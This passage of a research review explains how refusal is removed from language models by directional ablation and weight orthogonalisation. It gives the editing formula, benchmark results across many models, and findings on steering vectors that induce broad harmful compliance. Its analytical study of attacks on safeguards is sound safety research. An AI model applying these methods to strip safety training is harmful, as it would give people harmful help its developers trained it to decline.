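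An attacker can repeat the step to remove several directions, but each removal restricts the model further. Removing (0, 1, 0) as well would leave the new request at (0.32, 0, −0.24), and the model could no longer use the second number for anything. "Abliteration" is the popular name for removing refusal by editing the weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reviews several methods that remove more than one direction and concludes that even if refusal takes up several dimensions, an attacker may not need to remove them all.

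### The same edit in the weights

Arditi and colleagues also proved that a single edit to the weights, which they call weight orthogonalisation, has the same effect as ablating activations everywhere. The proof uses the fact that every activation in the residual stream is a sum of outputs from the model's parts.

Suppose the activation (2, 1, 2) is the sum of an embedding (1, 0, 1), an attention output (2, 1, −1) and a feedforward output (−1, 0, 2). Their components along r̂ are 1.4, 0.4 and 1, which add up to 2.8. Subtracting each vector's component along r̂ leaves (0.16, 0, −0.12), (1.76, 1, −1.32) and (−1.6, 0, 1.2). These add up to (0.32, 1, −0.24), the same vector that ablation gave. If no part's output has a component along r̂, their sum has none either.

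A part writes by multiplying a vector t, which it has computed, by a weight matrix W. The product Wt is a mixture of the columns of W. Removing the component along r̂ from every column therefore removes it from everything the part could write:

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

Here r̂ᵀW contains each column's component along r̂. The edit must cover every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding table, as well as any constant vectors the layers add.

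The toy example kept the attention and feedforward outputs fixed. In a real model, these parts would read the changed embedding and write something different. To complete the proof, imagine two copies of a model. In one, a program ablates the activations as the model runs. The other runs normally with edited weights. Both start from the same embedding, with no component along r̂. Now suppose that at some point both hold the same activation x, with r̂·x = 0. The next part reads the same x in both copies, so it computes the same t. In the copy with ablation, the part adds Wt and the program removes the component along r̂:

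x + Wt − r̂(r̂·x) − r̂(r̂·Wt) = x + Wt − r̂(r̂·Wt)

The term r̂(r̂·x) disappears because r̂·x = 0. In the copy with edited weights, the part adds W′t, which equals Wt − r̂(r̂·Wt), so both copies again hold the same activation, still with no component along r̂. The same argument applies through the last layer, so the two copies give identical probabilities for the next token.

The equivalence also holds when only one part of the model is edited. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that editing that part's output matrix has exactly the same effect on everything downstream as removing the component from the part's output. Subtraction can also be done in the weights. Arditi and colleagues note that subtracting r at one layer is the same as subtracting it from the constant vector that the previous layer's feedforward network adds.

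"Activations only" and "weights changed" therefore describe the access an attacker used, and both can have the same effect on the model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the two forms of ablation interchangeably in its experiments but assigns them to different threat models. A customer who could make a provider's program ablate a direction everywhere would get the same model behaviour as someone running a copy with edited weights. Fine-tuning also changes weights, but it can alter a model in ways that removing one direction cannot reproduce.

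The proof also assumes that a matrix's output goes straight into the residual stream, but Google's Gemma 2 models rescale the output first. If the rescaling doubled the third number, the edited attention output (1.76, 1, −1.32) would become (1.76, 1, −2.64), and its component along r̂ would be about −1.06 instead of 0. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) quotes the maker of an altered Gemma 2 model, who found that, because of this rescaling, editing the weights gave different results from editing the activations. The edit also shifted the refusal direction less in this model than in an altered Llama 3.1 model. In models with this design, a result from ablating activations may not hold when the weights are edited instead.

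### What "without retraining" means

Weight orthogonalisation changes the model's weights "without retraining" in the sense that the attacker takes no gradient steps and needs no harmful answers for the model to learn from.

In ordinary training, a program runs the model on many examples. For each one, it measures the error, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. Arditi and colleagues only ran their models forwards, then used the formula for W′ to get the new weights in one calculation.

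The attacker must still collect harmful and harmless requests, run the model on them and compare candidate directions to find the one that scores best. The comparison took Arditi and colleagues about an hour for their largest models, which have 72 billion parameters. This search is a form of optimisation, though it doesn't use gradients.

Other kinds of steering do not fully meet this definition. Wang and Shu take no gradient steps, but they compute the vector from bad answers, one per prompt, written by a model without safety training. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work is described in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, find refusal directions by gradient descent, so they train the vector but leave the model's weights fixed. *Representation Engineering* includes a method that trains small added matrices to reproduce the effect of steering. An attacker who computes a vector from a fine-tuned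 model relies on training that somebody has already done.

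## Evidence that the arithmetic removes refusal

Directional ablation always deletes a component from an activation, but only experiments can show whether the model then stops refusing. In the first large set of experiments, 13 models did. Later studies covered more and newer models, with less uniform results.

### The founding experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on 100 harmful requests each. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. With one direction ablated, the models refused far fewer, and the judge model flagged unsafe content in their replies.

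They also ran the test in reverse, adding the direction to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance. Together, the two tests show that these models need the direction to refuse and that adding it is enough to make them refuse. Gemma's mention of danger also fits the suspicion that the direction represents danger rather than refusal.

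A third experiment used an attack that doesn't edit activations. An adversarial suffix is a string of odd-looking text that gets the model to comply with a harmful request when added to it. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran each one alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations had a large component along the refusal direction when the request was alone or had the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, the component fell to about the level of harmless requests, and the attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is good evidence that the direction plays a part in ordinary refusals, though it comes from one small model and one suffix.

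### What the system prompt changes

Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard test with 159 harmful requests and its own judge model, to compare their edit with other attacks. They edited the weights, which has the same effect as ablating the activations. HarmBench runs each model with its default system prompt, a text that the developer or operator places before the user's message. They also ran the edited models without the system prompt. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

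| Model | No attack | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The edited Llama 2 70B fulfilled 7 of the 159 requests with its system prompt and 100 without it. The prompt made little difference to the Qwen models, two of which fulfilled slightly more requests with it.

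Llama 2's system prompt includes an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is short and has no such instruction. Arditi and colleagues speculate that the edit disables the refusals learned in training but leaves intact the model's ability to follow instructions, including an instruction not to cause harm. If they are right, an edited Llama 2 can still recognise many harmful requests and decline them when told to. The direction would then control what the model does by default, and the model would have at least one other way of declining.

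The relevant column depends on the attacker. Someone who runs a downloaded model can delete the system prompt, so the right-hand column describes the danger from open weights. The middle column is closer to the case of a customer who could ablate a direction through a provider's service but could not remove the provider's system prompt. With the system prompt in place, an attack that searches for a separate adversarial suffix for each request worked better than the edit on Llama 2, succeeding on 34.5 per cent of requests for the 7B model and 36.0 per cent for the 70B model.

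Wang and Shu had already found Llama 2 harder to attack, using a method that adds a steering vector instead of ablating a direction. Their method cut refusals of harmful requests from 81.92 to 1.73 per cent on Vicuna 7B, but only from 75.58 to 48.27 per cent on Llama 2 7B. They suspect the vector worked less well on Llama 2 because the misaligned text they computed it from was too different from what the model would normally write.

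When Wang and Shu had the models choose between two given answers, refusals on Llama 2 fell much further, from 75.96 to 23.08 per cent, while Vicuna still refused more than half the time. The format of the question therefore affects which model looks safer. The replies were also often of little practical use. One steered model agreed to write code for sending spam, but Wang and Shu describe the result as clearly poor and think the steering vector itself may have lowered the quality.

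### Newer and larger models

Later studies found much more variation between models. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) covered 16 models and counted the remaining refusals in eight of them, all edited with the same tool. The eight edited models still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. The lowest count came from Zephyr 7B, which may have refused little before the edit because its developers had left safety out of its training. The other seven refused between 16 and 54.

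The study with the largest models, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), applied one standard edit to 24 open-weight models from ten developers, with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion parameters. Refusals fell by an average of 15.5 percentage points for requests about cybercrime and 22.3 points for requests about misinformation. The effect varied much more between individual models than between these two topics, even within a family. The overall refusal rate fell by 38.9 points for Qwen3 8B and by 1.4 points for Qwen3 14B. The rate for Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters, did not change.

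These averages look weak next to the results from 2024, partly because Hadetskyi and colleagues attempted something narrower. Their employer, the security company Cracken AI, wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but not with other harms. They computed the direction from requests about cybersecurity only, and edited no more than 30 per cent of each model's layers. They class five of the 24 models as resistant to this selective edit, but add that other tools can remove the refusals from some of these, including Mistral Large.

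Hadetskyi and colleagues had their main success with Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. On their own test requests, the edit cut the model's refusals about cybersecurity from 100 to 7 per cent. The edited model still refused every request for explicit content and between 44 and 88 per cent of requests in the four other categories. On requests compiled from established benchmarks, refusals about cybercrime fell only from 88 to 51 per cent. The researchers noticed that the edited models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to compute the direction. Size alone therefore does not protect a model, but results from one set of requests can exaggerate how generally an edit works.

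The same study found that the type of safety training was the best predictor of how much refusal a model lost. However, the effect of the training is hard to separate from the effect of the developer. For example, the training method the study associates with low susceptibility occurs only in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and one of the Qwen3 models, Qwen3 8B, was among the most susceptible in the study.

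Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested the effect of training more cleanly by comparing six versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its developers had used different combinations of four methods to build safety into the pretraining data: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, tagging harmful material and adding examples of refusals. Before the edit, the version with only filtering and rewriting refused more harmful requests than any other, but it lost many of those refusals afterward. The version with all four methods still refused most of the 50 harmful requests after the edit. Agnihotri and colleagues infer that combining methods spreads safety over more of the model's internal features, which would make it harder to remove with one edit.

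Their attack may have been too weak to support this, though. They say they subtracted each group's mean from its activations before looking for the direction in which the activations varied most. That gives harmful and harmless requests the same mean, zero, which removes the difference that Arditi and colleagues measure. The direction the attack removed must still have overlapped with refusal in some models, because Llama 3.3 70B lost many of its refusals. In models that kept refusing, such as Qwen3 14B, the attack may have left the refusal direction in place.

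The most recent evidence comes from *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026). It pairs five older models with newer releases from the same developers and tests each model on 972 harmful requests that were not used to choose the edits. A tight cap limited how much each edit could change the model's output on harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, as classified by a judge model. The last column gives the lowest percentage among the four or five main edits Young tried on each model.

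| Model | Unedited | After removing the difference between means | Lowest after any main edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 73.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3 | 90.1 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small (2024) | 55.7 | 32.8 | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 |
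| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 20.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.5 | 54.6 | 18.0 |

Under this cap, the plain edit left much of the refusal in most models, and in four of the five pairs it left more in the newer release. It had no effect on Gemma 4. But Gemma 4 was also the model that lost its refusals most completely, under a method that fits changes to the weights by optimisation and doesn't estimate a refusal direction.

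The cap also affects the results. People have published edited versions of some of these models online. One version of Qwen3.8 27B refused only 1.4 per cent of the requests, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7 per cent. Their average scores on five capability tests stayed within a point of the originals', although their output on harmless requests had shifted further than in Young's best edits. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits on the refusal that a more persistent attacker would face.

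### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues claimed in their title that a single direction mediates refusal, but several groups have since found more than one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting mean activations. They wanted each direction to make a model answer harmful requests when removed and refuse harmless ones when added, with as little other change as possible.

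Researchers found whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone consists of every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. Suppose that (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and every such sum of the two control refusal in a toy model. Then (0.6, 0, 0.8) also controls refusal, because it is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A researcher who computed the difference between means and got (0.6, 0, 0.8) would find that it worked, and could easily conclude that no other direction did.

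The directions in the cone might still all reflect one mechanism. Even if two directions are at right angles, removing one in an early layer may change how much later layers write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a stricter test: removing either direction must leave the model's use of the other unchanged across the layers. They found several directions that passed and still controlled refusal, and they conclude that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

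*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 categories and computes a direction for each. It compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were distinct but related. Yet steering along any of them gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The researchers attribute this to a core of refusal features that all the categories share, while features specific to each category shape the style of the refusal. When they ablated directions instead of adding them, several components of refusal remained.

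Hadetskyi and colleagues made a similar comparison by subject in five models. The directions for violence and for illegal goods were almost the same, with a similarity of 0.94, while the direction for cybersecurity was less similar to the others, at 0.56 to 0.70. They also argue that refusal is spread over many layers, especially in very large models that divide computation among many specialised subnetworks. Arditi and colleagues had found that editing a few middle layers could have as much effect as editing all of them, but this did not hold in the newer models.

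Some later work suggests that refusal is relatively simple. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites one study in which a single dimension was enough to steer safety refusals, and another in which one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama 3 8B while smaller directions, such as one for role-play, adjusted it.

"A single direction" is too simple a description of how models work, but the security claim requires only one edit that works. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated directions they had found by gradient descent, their attack succeeded about as often as it did with the plain difference between means, because the simpler method already worked on those models.

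The security claim is somewhat less general as a result. If refusal in a new model depends on several mechanisms, removing one direction may leave much of it in place, and the figures for Olmo 3.1 fit this explanation. But there are others. The Gemma and OLMo models in Young's comparison all rescale each part's output, which makes an edit to the weights incomplete. Correcting one of the edits for this rescaling reduced refusals in all four models, though by only 7.5 points on Olmo 3.1. Later layers may also compensate for what an edit removes. Young did not measure how many dimensions refusal occupies in any of the models, so the remaining refusals cannot settle the dispute.

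Premise 2 therefore holds well for the chat models of 2023 and 2024. For the newest models, the safer claim is that someone with the weights can remove most refusals with an edit that takes little compute, though that edit may not amount to removing one direction.

### How far to trust the refusal counts

All of these results depend on deciding which replies are refusals. Wang and Shu, Young's 2025 comparison, and Hadetskyi and colleagues all searched for set phrases. Phrase search tends to overstate the success of jailbreak prompts, but it often understates the success of edits, because edited models still add disclaimers when they answer and phrase search counts those replies as refusals. Young found that, of 900 replies from edited models, phrase search counted 72.2 per cent as non-refusals, while a trained classifier counted 95.7 per cent.

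The size of the error also depends on how much of the reply the search covers. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, phrase search over whole replies counted 8.4 percentage points more refusals than the judge model did. When the search covered only the opening of each reply, the two methods agreed almost exactly on average, but they still differed by 7 points, in either direction, for a typical edited model. A difference of 7 points between models could therefore come entirely from the measure. The two methods also agreed on individual replies much less often for edited models than for the originals.

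Judge models also make mistakes. The judge in that study had matched human labels better than phrase search in earlier work, but nobody had checked it against human labels on the output of edited models. Agnihotri and colleagues ran a small check of this kind. Two people labelled 200 replies from edited and unedited models and agreed on 195. The correlation with their labels was about 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.75 for phrase search. Some smaller judge models did much worse, and one correlated negatively with the human labels.

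When edited versions of the eight larger models gave replies that Young's judge did not count as refusals, HarmBench's classifier rated only 75.1 per cent of those replies as harmful. A fall in refusals from 90 to 10 per cent therefore doesn't mean the model now gives harmful help with 90 per cent of requests.

Choosing the best of many attempts also biases the result. Suppose an attacker makes 100 edited versions of a model, each with a true refusal rate of 20 per cent on harmful requests, and tests every version on a fresh set of 100 such requests. By luck alone, the version that refuses least will probably refuse only about 10, so an attacker who reports that figure will report about half the true rate. Arditi and colleagues and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* both avoided this bias by choosing the edit on one set of requests and measuring it on another.

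The bias is larger when a study picks the best reply to each request from any version of the model, just as a prompt attack succeeds more often with more tries. This could still be a fair measure of the danger from an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, but it would overstate the danger from someone who needs the model's help because they don't know enough to judge the answer.

Even without deliberate selection, results vary from run to run. Young repeated the edits to the two smallest models, changing only the random starting point of the search, except in three runs where a technical setting also changed. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. One apparent difference between the older and the newer model disappeared. Most published figures, including those for the larger models in the table, come from a single run.

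None of these problems is big enough to explain the central finding. An increase from 0 to 79.9 per cent on HarmBench, or a drop in refusals from 89.9 to 1.4 per cent, is far larger than the errors researchers have measured. The problems do undermine claims that one model resists an edit somewhat better than another.

### What the edit costs in capability

Arditi and colleagues found that the edit did little damage to the models' general abilities, which makes it much more dangerous than one that stopped refusals by damaging the model in general. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU, on a science test and on a school mathematics test changed by no more than 1.5 points, and some rose. Llama 3 70B's MMLU score went from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent.

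The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. All five of these models did worse on it, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions touch on conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which a chat model might normally decline to discuss or hedge about. Wollschläger and colleagues found larger losses, of 3.0 to 8.3 points, in seven other models when they ablated the difference between means. Directions they trained to leave other behaviour unchanged reduced the loss by 40 per cent on average, so part of the damage came from using an imprecise direction and not from the loss of refusal.

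MMLU may understate the damage the edit does to a model's capabilities, because its multiple-choice questions mostly test stored knowledge. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell by at most 2.8 points across 24 models, and they conclude that the edit doesn't affect general capabilities. Young's 2025 comparison also used problems that take several steps of arithmetic, where an early mistake makes the final answer wrong. One tool's edit lowered Yi 1.5 9B's score on these problems from 70.89 to 52.08 per cent, but lowered its MMLU score by less than 2 points.

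Another tool's edit to the same model slightly raised its arithmetic score, which suggests that removing refusal need not cause the loss. However, the comparison counts refusals only for the first tool, and the second may have preserved arithmetic ability by removing less of the refusal. With the first tool, more damage did not bring more compliance, since the models whose output on harmless requests changed most also kept refusing most.

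The edits in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* mostly did little harm, with average changes across five tests ranging from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. But one edit to Gemma 4 lowered its score on a programming test by 53 points, even though the edit stayed within the cap on side effects. The cap applied only to the first token of each reply, and a model can begin an answer normally and still get the rest wrong.

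These tests measure whether an edited model is as capable as before, not how well it performs the harmful task. The same paper cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

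## Whether a model that no longer refuses is unaligned

An edited model that writes a phishing email on request has lost the refusal behavior its developer trained into it. Whether that makes it unaligned depends on what "unaligned" means. The word could mean that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, that it can no longer tell them from harmless ones and would call the phishing email harmless if asked, or that it has started doing harm nobody requested, such as deceiving its own user.

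Most tests of edited models measure only refusal, which is an imperfect guide even to whether a model fulfils harmful requests. Across the 42 edited models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the share of non-refusing replies that HarmBench's classifier rated as harmful ranged from 48.1 to 88.8 per cent. With a second classifier, WildGuard, the share ranged from 15.8 to 75.9 per cent.

A model that helps with a harmful request while still calling it harmful is hard to classify. Suppose an edited model writes a phishing email and, when asked whether the email could hurt anyone, answers that the recipients could lose their savings. Safety training has failed, because it was meant to prevent the email. But the model can still tell what is harmful, and nothing suggests that it would send such emails unprompted. The edited Llama 2 70B behaved somewhat like this. It fulfilled most harmful requests,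 but very few when its system prompt told it to avoid harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal in the activations

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmfulness and refusal in the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. Chat programs mark the end of a user's request with a few formatting tokens. Without these tokens, the models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal forms there. The researchers therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last formatting token.

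Separating harmfulness from refusal in a model's activations requires looking at its mistakes, because among the requests it handles correctly, the harmful ones are also the refused ones. When the model wrongly accepted harmful requests, their activations at the last token of the request were close to those of other harmful requests, but at the last formatting token they were closer to those of other accepted requests. When it wrongly refused harmless requests, their activations were close to those of other harmless requests at the last token of the request, but closer to those of other refused requests at the last formatting token.

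*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for this grouping. By the last formatting token, the model might have misclassified the harmful requests it accepts, so the activations there could still represent harmfulness.

To test this, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last formatting token, each as a difference between means. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so they needed a question that a model would answer affirmatively if it recognised harm. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

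The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, because a refusal might also begin with "No". Slides by Zhao and colleagues give a stronger example, in which the user wants to make a bomb. The model correctly answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The refusal direction therefore pushes the model towards words of refusal even when they give the wrong answer, while the harmfulness direction changes the answer about harm.

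In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the refusal and harmfulness directions is only about 0.1. If both have length 1, removing the refusal direction from the harmfulness direction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.995. Ablating the refusal direction where the two are this different would barely change the representation of harm.

Zhao and colleagues found that a fine-tuning attack left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested "abliterated" models, whose refusal had been removed by editing the weights. The main comparison covered four small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, each in three versions: pretrained only, trained for chat, and abliterated. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each version and measured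 how well it separated new ones. The score was the chance that a random harmful request lies further along the direction than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.982, and the abliterated versions scored within 0.003 of the chat versions.

However, the pretrained versions scored nearly as well. A model can distinguish harmful from harmless requests before any safety training, so the fact that it can do so afterwards is poor evidence that the safety training remains. Training on text about crime and its victims presumably teaches the distinction, and safety training connects it to refusal.

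The connection can also fail in models with unedited weights. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined three kinds of jailbreak prompt. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and those that hid the request in computer code suppressed both the signal and refusal. Once the models began to write harmful replies, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the first two kinds and weakly for the third. Chua and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harmful content while producing it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful requests registered as dangerous partway through the model but still led to a harmful answer.

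"Recognise" may be too strong a word for this. Chua and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and text about explosives differs from text about gardening in more than its harmfulness. They also found that the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap heavily in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and separate only in later ones, so an edit in the middle layers could damage both.

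### Moral judgement after the edit

A detector can find a pattern in the activations that has no effect on what the model writes. A more direct test is to remove refusal and then ask the model for moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, did this with three open-weight models and 48 scenarios in which the model had to choose between answers. The table gives percentages before and after editing the weights to remove the refusal direction.

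| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Moral scenarios judged correctly, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5 | 0.0 | 75 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0 | 47.5 | 75 | 60.4 |

When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing altogether, and their moral judgement changed no more than it did when random directions were removed. Llama still refused about half as often as before and got 7 more scenarios wrong. Removing random directions of the same size left Llama's accuracy at about 75 per cent, so this loss was specific to the refusal direction. Even removing the refusal direction at half strength made Llama's judgement worse, although the model still refused 90 per cent of harmful requests.

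Reblitz-Richardson explains the difference by what each model's refusals depend on. In another experiment, he copied parts of the activations from one request to a closely matched one and measured how much this changed refusal. In OLMo, refusal depended mostly on a narrow signal of harm, and about three-quarters of the influence on it came from outside the directions that represent moral content. In Llama, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, so a refusal direction computed from Llama would include some of that content. The explanation fits the results, but it is based on a few dozen pairs of requests and on models that differ in many other ways.

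OLMo and Qwen are therefore close to the hard case. They comply with harmful requests and still judge moral scenarios about as well as before. But the scenarios were separate from the harmful requests, so the test does not show that either model would condemn a request it had just fulfilled.

Even before the edit, OLMo's moral judgement had little influence on its compliance. It complied with borderline requests 77 per cent of the time when it had registered their moral content and 73 per cent of the time when it had not. Any moral judgement that remains after the edit therefore seems unlikely to restrain the model.

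### A vector from insecure code

Other vectors can change a model's behaviour more broadly than the refusal direction does. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on answers containing insecure code and found that the models also began to give disturbing answers to questions about power and society. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more broadly, it is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues asked whether a steering vector could produce the same effect in a model without that training.

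They first fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Then they gave the original and the fine-tuned copy the same requests, without the answers, and recorded the activations of both. The steering vector at each layer is:

v = mean of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Suppose two requests produce the activations (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 4) in the original model and (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 5) in the fine-tuned copy. The differences are (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1), so their average, v, is (2, 1, 1). Both models process the same text, so whatever it contributes equally to both cancels out, leaving the average change that the fine-tuning made. Cao and colleagues added a multiple of v to the original model's activations as it processed new requests and began its replies.

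They tested six models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 300 from a similar set, HEx-PHI. The table shows the percentage of requests that received an answer that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent.

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
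| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned copies in every comparison. The steered Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request across the two tests, including disinformation, malware and financial advice, although the vector came only from code. The steered models' answers also contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned copies' answers, so they would be easier to use. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects.

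The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The paper gives both 23.3 per cent and 33.6 per cent for what looks like the same setup with Qwen3.5 27B on StrongREJECT. Any StrongREJECT score above 0 also counted as harmful, so the useless reply about the neighbour's locked shed, which scored 0.125, would have counted. On HEx-PHI, where only the top harmfulness rating counted, the steered models did worse too.

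In a separate series on Qwen3.5 27B, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3 per cent at the weakest setting to 37.4 per cent at a middle one, then fell to 12.8 per cent and, at the strongest setting, to 0. Only 4 of the 313 replies at the strongest setting were coherent, so the fall to 0 does not show that the model's safety training had recovered.

A control experiment shows that the content of the fine-tuning matters. Cao and colleagues built another vector in the same way from a copy of the model trained on secure code. Steering with this vector produced no harmful answers to the 613 requests, and all but one of the replies were coherent. The copy itself, however, gave harmful answers to 9.9 per cent of one set of requests and 15.0 per cent of the other. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusal in ways that the average difference in activations does not capture.

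Despite the paper's title, its main tests do not measure emergent misalignment as Betley and colleagues described it. Every request in StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI is for something harmful, so a model that had only stopped refusing would score badly on both. Cao and colleagues cite the point that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct harmful requests while misbehaving in open-ended conversation. Their results are good evidence that a vector from one narrow subject can break refusal in many others, but they are not evidence that the steered model would do harm unprompted.

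These vectors also meet the condition "without retraining" only when they are applied, because someone must first fine-tune a copy of the model to obtain them. An attacker who has done that already has a model that gives harmful answers. The vector may still be worth extracting, because it had a stronger effect than the fine-tuning and leaves the original weights unchanged.

There may be easier methods. Cao and colleagues cite work by Dunefsky and Cohan, who optimised a vector to make a model write vulnerable code and found that the same vector also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. This required gradient descent on the vector but no fine-tuned model.

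### Persona and emotion vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 in work on monitoring and controlling such traits. Cao and colleagues cite this work as a further indication that steering can cause broad misbehaviour.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built vectors of this kind for honesty and compassion. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw while reviewing code, and the affected user asked about it. They used one system prompt to tell the model to report the mistake truthfully and another to tell it to deflect. They then computed a direction that separated the activations for the two kinds of reply.

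Herbster and colleagues used steering as a defence. When a system prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to deceive, steering towards honesty raised its honesty score to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, depending on the method. The same direction restored honesty in a model with emergent misalignment. An attacker would want the opposite effect. The formula for activation addition works with either sign, but success in making a model more honest does not guarantee that reversing the sign would make it less honest. Herbster and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that a single direction can both induce and remove emergent misalignment. But when Cao and colleagues kept only the strongest component of their vector, Qwen3.5 27B gave no coherent harmful answers, and the effect levelled off only at about ten components.

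The best evidence that arithmetic can make a model do harm nobody asked for comes from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. They made a vector for each of 171 emotion words without training the model. For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, averaged the activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed components from the vectors that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

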